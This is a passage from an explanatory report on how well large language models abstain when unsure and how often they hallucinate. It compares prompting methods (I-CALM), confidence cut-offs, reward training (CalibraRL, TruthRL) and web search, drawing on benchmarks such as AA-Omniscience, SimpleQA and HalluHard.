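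The minimal reasoning setting may have contributed to these results. Working out a threshold takes a few lines of algebra, and GPT-5 mini had little room to write them before answering. A model that reasons at length might calculate that it needs to be 99.4% sure, but it would still have to estimate its own chance of being right. Longer reasoning can also make a model confident in a guess, as it did for gpt-oss-20b with the date of Mylopoulos's fellowship. Nobody has yet run the I-CALM payoffs at several levels of reasoning effort to see which effect is stronger.

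### Letting the developer apply the threshold

If the model does not apply the threshold itself, the developer can ask for a confidence rating with each answer and discard the answers with low ratings. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with this simpler method. They asked for confidence without mentioning payoffs or principles, ranked the answers by the stated number, and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as many as I-CALM gave, so the two methods differed only in which answers they gave.

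I-CALM selected answers better than the simple cut-off did for two of the three models. On PopQA, 52% of Llama 3 8B's remaining answers were false with I-CALM, compared with 57% with the simple cut-off. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM's selectivity score was 0.38, compared with 0.33. The simple cut-off did better for GPT-5 mini, which Zong and colleagues used for most of their work. A developer using that model could leave out the payoffs and the principles, ask for a confidence number, and filter the answers in code.

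The right cut-off differs between models because they use the scale differently. GPT-5 mini spread its ratings over much of the range. GPT-4o mini rated most of its answers, including many false ones, between 0.9 and 1, so discarding answers rated below 0.7 would have removed few of its mistakes.

To find a suitable cut-off, a developer needs questions with known answers. The earlier version of the paper describes a procedure for this:

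1. Collect the model's answers and confidence ratings on a sample of questions, using its best guess wherever it declined.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the answers at or above it and how many of those are wrong.
3. Use these counts to calculate an upper limit on the true false-answer rate, allowing for chance and for the number of cut-offs tried.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off whose upper limit is within the target.

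The chosen cut-off then meets the target with 95% probability, provided that future questions resemble the sample. The procedure set a cut-off of 0.73 for GPT-5 mini with the full I-CALM prompt, using a fifth of PopQA as the sample and a target of 30%. On the remaining questions, 43% of the model's answers passed the cut-off, and 25% of those were false. This error rate was within the target, which the stated payoffs alone had not achieved.

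For a stricter target of 20%, the procedure found no acceptable cut-off with the full prompt. With a version that neither rewarded declining nor included the principles, it kept 23% of the answers, and 15% of those were false. No version of the prompt could meet a target of 10%, because too many answers were wrong even among those that GPT-5 mini rated most highly.

### Rare facts and harder questions

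Zong and colleagues also compared the most and least popular thirds of PopQA, measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia page. Compared with a prompt that only stated the penalty and asked for confidence, the reward for declining and the principles lowered GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate by 11 percentage points on the most popular third and 12 on the least popular. The rate on the least popular third started at 65%, so more than half of the answers the model still gave were false.

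On SimpleQA-Verified, where the models lacked most of the answers, the improvement nearly disappeared:

| Model | PopQA, question alone | PopQA, I-CALM | SimpleQA-Verified, question alone | SimpleQA-Verified, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 36% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 42% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 32% | 72.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 52% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
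| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 71% | 95.9% | 93.4% |

All the figures are false-answer rates. On SimpleQA-Verified, which has only 1,000 questions, the differences could be due to chance for every model except Llama 3 8B.

Given only the question, GPT-5 mini gave about 13 right answers and 87 wrong ones per 100 questions. With I-CALM, it gave about 9 or 10 right answers and 64 wrong ones, and declined 26 questions. I-CALM reduced the number of false answers by 23, but the remaining answers were no more reliable. Declining 26 questions at random would have produced almost exactly the same result. The simple confidence cut-off did slightly better when it answered the same share of questions, with 84.6% of its answers false.

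The principles did some harm on these questions, where GPT-4o mini had few correct answers to lose. When Zong and colleagues added them to its prompt, the model withheld 45% of its errors instead of 35%, but kept only 67% of its correct answers instead of 83%.

On TriviaQA, where the facts are better known, most of the models had few errors to remove. GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate fell only from 14.5% to 13.6%. Llama 3 8B seemed to improve far more, from 43% to 28%, but nearly all of this gain came from the version that only stated the penalty and asked for confidence. The model still answered 99.5% of the questions with that version, so abstention cannot explain the gain. The new format may have helped the model recall facts, or led it to write answers that the automatic grader could match more easily.

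## Abstention training and web search compared with prompting

On SimpleQA-Verified, I-CALM led GPT-5 mini to answer less often, but 87% of the answers it still gave were false. A developer who gets such a result can switch to a model better trained on when to decline, or add a search tool so the model doesn't depend on its weights alone. AA-Omniscience helps assess the first option because it gives many models the same prompt. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) helps assess the second because it tested two leading models with and without search.

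### The same prompt for every model

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience with an automated system that used GPT-5 to write questions from official documentation and other established sources. The system then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or tested knowledge of a single document. Several contract law cases address "remoteness of damage", so it narrowed a question about them to a 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. The researchers also tested models from several companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. This selection for difficulty partly explains the high error rates, and users asking everyday questions should see fewer errors.

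The system prompt names the topic and instructs the model to give only the answer, or to state clearly that it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A hedged reply can count as an abstention. In one example from the grading instructions, the model responds that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers. This is graded "not attempted", even though one of the two is right.

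The benchmark's main score, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt allows models to decline but does not mention this scoring, so the results depend on how cautious each model is when given only that permission. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

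The last two columns here are calculations from the published rates, leaving partially correct answers aside:

| Model, November 2025 | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest guessing rate of the models tested, less than a third of GPT-5's, but its answers were about as likely to be false as GPT-5's. It had learned far fewer of the facts, so it had to decline much more often to be equally reliable.

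In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others. It also changed the grading model and warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

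The latest results, from early November, show how differently the best models now behave. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, and a guessing rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. We can work out the rest from these figures:

| Model, November 2026 | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | False-answer rate |
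|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |

Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, but also 17 fewer wrong ones. When Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest guessing rate, 4%. It answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, since its net score was not in the top three and third place was 46. A model that knows very little can have an even lower guessing rate. Before the new version came out, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. A model with only a billion parameters can't have stored many of these facts, so it probably declined nearly every question.

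### How much of the difference comes from training

Every model gets the same prompt, so differences in the models or their settings must explain why one guesses six times as often as another. But the models differ in size, training data and reasoning as well as in any training to abstain, and the benchmark does not separate the effects of these differences.

Comparing models with similar accuracy helps a little to separate changes in abstention from changes in knowledge. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 56% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The guessing rate fell from 88% to about 49%, so wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to 22%. Google had evidently changed how the model behaves when it lacks an answer, without much change in how many answers it knows.

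In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had similar accuracy, but 54% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were false, compared with 76% of o4-mini's. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it answered as few as the newer model, it would have given about 12 right answers per 100 questions. The newer model gave 22, so it was far more selective than random refusal would be. OpenAI's figures don't show which part of the newer model's training made the difference.

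The same prompt can also affect models differently, as the instruction to abstain did in the 14-model experiment, so models may rank differently under another prompt. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 could favour or disadvantage models from the same family.

### Rewarding a model for declining

A cleaner test is to train copies of one model with different rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CalibraRL* with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three sets of questions. Every method received the same five Wikipedia passages for each question, so these are not closed-book tests, and a model can sometimes decline because the passages lack the answer.

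All the reward-based versions used reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to the same question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The simplest version gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Another, called TruthRL, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CalibraRL, refines the second scheme. It uses the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer as a measure of confidence, *c*, and sets the rewards as follows:

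- A right answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − *c*)², so a confident right answer earns slightly more than a hesitant one.
- A wrong answer earns −1 − 0.5*c*². With confidence of 0.9 it loses 1.41 points, and with 0.3 it loses 1.05.
- Declining earns between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on how the model's other responses to that question turned out. If it answered six times and was wrong five times, declining earns 0.44. If it was right five times, declining loses 0.44.

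The last rule discourages the model from declining questions it can usually answer. It also removes the need to label in advance which facts the model knows.

Zhang and colleagues report combined measures, from which we can calculate the outcomes for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer only when confident | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 57% |
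| Trained with 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | 51% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 37% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 31% |

Compared with the prompt alone, CalibraRL removed two thirds of the wrong answers and lost only one right answer per 100 questions. If the model had declined the same number of extra questions at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers per 100. The training therefore made the model much better at choosing which answers to withhold.

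The second row adds evidence that OpenAI's argument about right-or-wrong grading lacked. When training gave no credit for declining and no penalty for errors, the model almost stopped declining. When training deducted a point for each wrong answer, it declined nearly half of the questions. The model was small and had documents to read, but the comparison changes the reward while keeping the training method the same, which a survey of benchmarks cannot do.

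That row also shows that CalibraRL answered fewer questions correctly than the model trained only to be right (26.5% compared with 49.5%), a drawback that doesn't appear in the comparison with prompting. Some of the other model's extra right answers were probably guesses, but a developer who chose CalibraRL would give up 23 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 38 wrong ones.

It is less clear that CalibraRL's more elaborate rewards improve on TruthRL's. On these questions, they removed about seven more wrong answers per 100 than TruthRL's, but also seven more right ones. Averaged over the three sets of questions, right answers minus wrong ones came to 21.8 points for CalibraRL and 21.9 for TruthRL. With Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL scored higher, 20.9 points to 15.4.

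On TriviaQA, CalibraRL raised Llama 3 8B's right answers from 51% with prompting to 61% and reduced its wrong answers from 24% to 15%, so the training probably also taught the model to use the passages better. Some of the model's caution carried over to HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. A copy trained on TriviaQA still gave more wrong answers than right ones there, but the gap was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 11.6 with the prompt alone.

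After this kind of training, the model still needs a system prompt that tells it to answer only when confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". The training changes how well the model follows that instruction.

### Supplying the missing fact

Retrieval raises the information bound by adding information from outside the weights, so it can give a user a fact the model lacks. Abstention training can't do this because it only teaches the model to decline to answer.

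In an early experiment, *HaluEval* (2023) compared retrieval with chain-of-thought on the same task. Researchers showed ChatGPT a question with either a right answer or an invented one, and asked whether the answer was hallucinated. Guessing would be right about half the time. ChatGPT was right 62.59% of the time on its own, 76.83% when given relevant facts from Wikipedia, and 59.58% when asked to reason step by step instead. Recognising an invented answer is a different task from not inventing one, and ChatGPT was then much weaker than current models. Still, the retrieved facts gave ChatGPT something to check the answer against, which it didn't have when reasoning only from what it already knew.

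On short questions, search now supplies most of the missing facts. Fan and colleagues cite a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. About 3% of the benchmark's answers may be wrong, so little room remains for improvement. Without search, GPT-5 answered 41.4% correctly at low effort in the 14-model experiment.

Google's FACTS benchmark points the same way. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores from its closed-book test and its search test:

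| Model | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The three models' scores were much closer together with search than without it. The two tests may use different questions, though, so the gap between the columns is only a rough measure of how much search helps. Claude's low closed-book score could reflect a tendency to decline to answer as well as missing knowledge.

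### Longer conversations with cited sources

Each SimpleQA question can be answered with a single fact that someone has already published, while HalluHard requires long answers in conversations about specialist subjects. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One is whether a court would admit testimony about a defendant's travel plans, and another is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular communication protocol.

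After the model answers, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, an automated judge extracts individual claims from the answers, looks up the sources cited for them, and reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source is missing or wrong, or if the source doesn't support it. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three non-coding fields and checked up to five claims per answer. For coding, they used all 200 opening questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, import or function call.

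Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims about research to test the judge. The judge agreed with their consensus on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 92.5%.

| Hallucination rate by field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
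| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The gains were largest for research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on coding, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

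A true statement counts as a hallucination here if its citation is wrong, so the 60% figure for Claude without search is not the share of its statements that were false. A model without search has to recall citations from memory. Search makes them much easier to find, so some of the improvement comes from better citations rather than truer claims. Outside coding, each figure is a share of the claims made, like a false-answer rate, so it does not measure how often a model declined to make a claim.

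### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search nearly solves the problem of invented references. In the research questions, the share of claims with a missing or wrong source fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Subtracting these figures from the total hallucination rates gives the claims that cited a genuine source but went beyond what it says:

| Model, research questions | Missing or wrong source | Genuine source, unsupported claim | Total |
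|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.2 made the second kind of error almost as often with search as without it. But search gave more of its claims a real source, so the share of those claims that were unsupported fell from 66% to 49%. For Claude, that share fell much further, from 74% to 24%.

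Such errors are hard for a user to notice because the link works and the source is relevant. For example, one model wrote that the SimpleQA paper gathers questions on "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and presents a set of factual questions, but the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

Fan and colleagues offer two reasons why these errors persist. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model could confirm that a paper existed without reading its details. Titles also appear all over the web, but the details are only in the full text, so a model is more likely to have learned a paper's title than its findings. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers, and this may explain much of the difference between them. If so, Claude's lower rate is partly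 due to choosing sources that are easier to read, rather than reading them more carefully.

A search can also fail because the model writes the wrong query. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a user asking about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Knowledge in the weights therefore still matters when the model can look things up.

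Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates also rose as conversations on legal, research and medical questions went on, but not in conversations about coding. Fan and colleagues attribute this exception to follow-up questions that narrowed the coding task, for example to fixing one function.

### More reasoning produced more claims

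Fan and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on the legal questions, without search. The third column counts the claims the judge extracted, up to a maximum of 1,500:

| Model | Effort | Claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 1,267 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 1,449 | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 1,472 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 1,477 | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 1,184 | 46.2% |
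| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 1,389 | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 1,454 | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on produced the largest gain, as in the closed-book tests. As reasoning increased further, GPT-5.2's rate rose and fell, and Claude's hardly changed. Both models also wrote longer answers with more claims and more distinct references, which Fan and colleagues argue creates more opportunities to hallucinate.

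Longer answers don't automatically raise the rate, because it is a share of the claims, but they can raise the number of unsupported claims a user reads. Claude's sample contained about 547 unsupported claims at low effort and 651 at high effort, even though the rate fell slightly. The true increase was probably larger, because the judge took at most five claims from each answer. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell enough to outweigh the extra claims. A developer may therefore get somewhat fewer false statements by asking for shorter answers, although HalluHard did not test that instruction.

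### Declining what is invented, guessing what is obscure

To see when models abstain, Fan and colleagues wrote another 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers that do not exist. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and to hallucinate when it was real but obscure.

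Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title never appears in the training text, while an obscure one appears just often enough to make a guess seem worthwhile. This is consistent with tests of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals, where recognising a name suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the fact. It may also help explain why gpt-oss-20b did better with longer reasoning on PhantomBench's invented terms than on SimpleQA's real people.

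Reasoning affected abstention differently across models. GPT-5.2 declined far more often with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. AbstentionBench's finding that reasoning training reduced abstention therefore does not hold for every newer model.

The weakness on obscure subjects also affects search, because many products let the model decide when to use the tool, and a model that mistakes a guess for knowledge is unlikely to look it up. Jackson and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated models may search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do. A developer can prevent missed searches by requiring one for every factual question, but this makes answers slower and more expensive.
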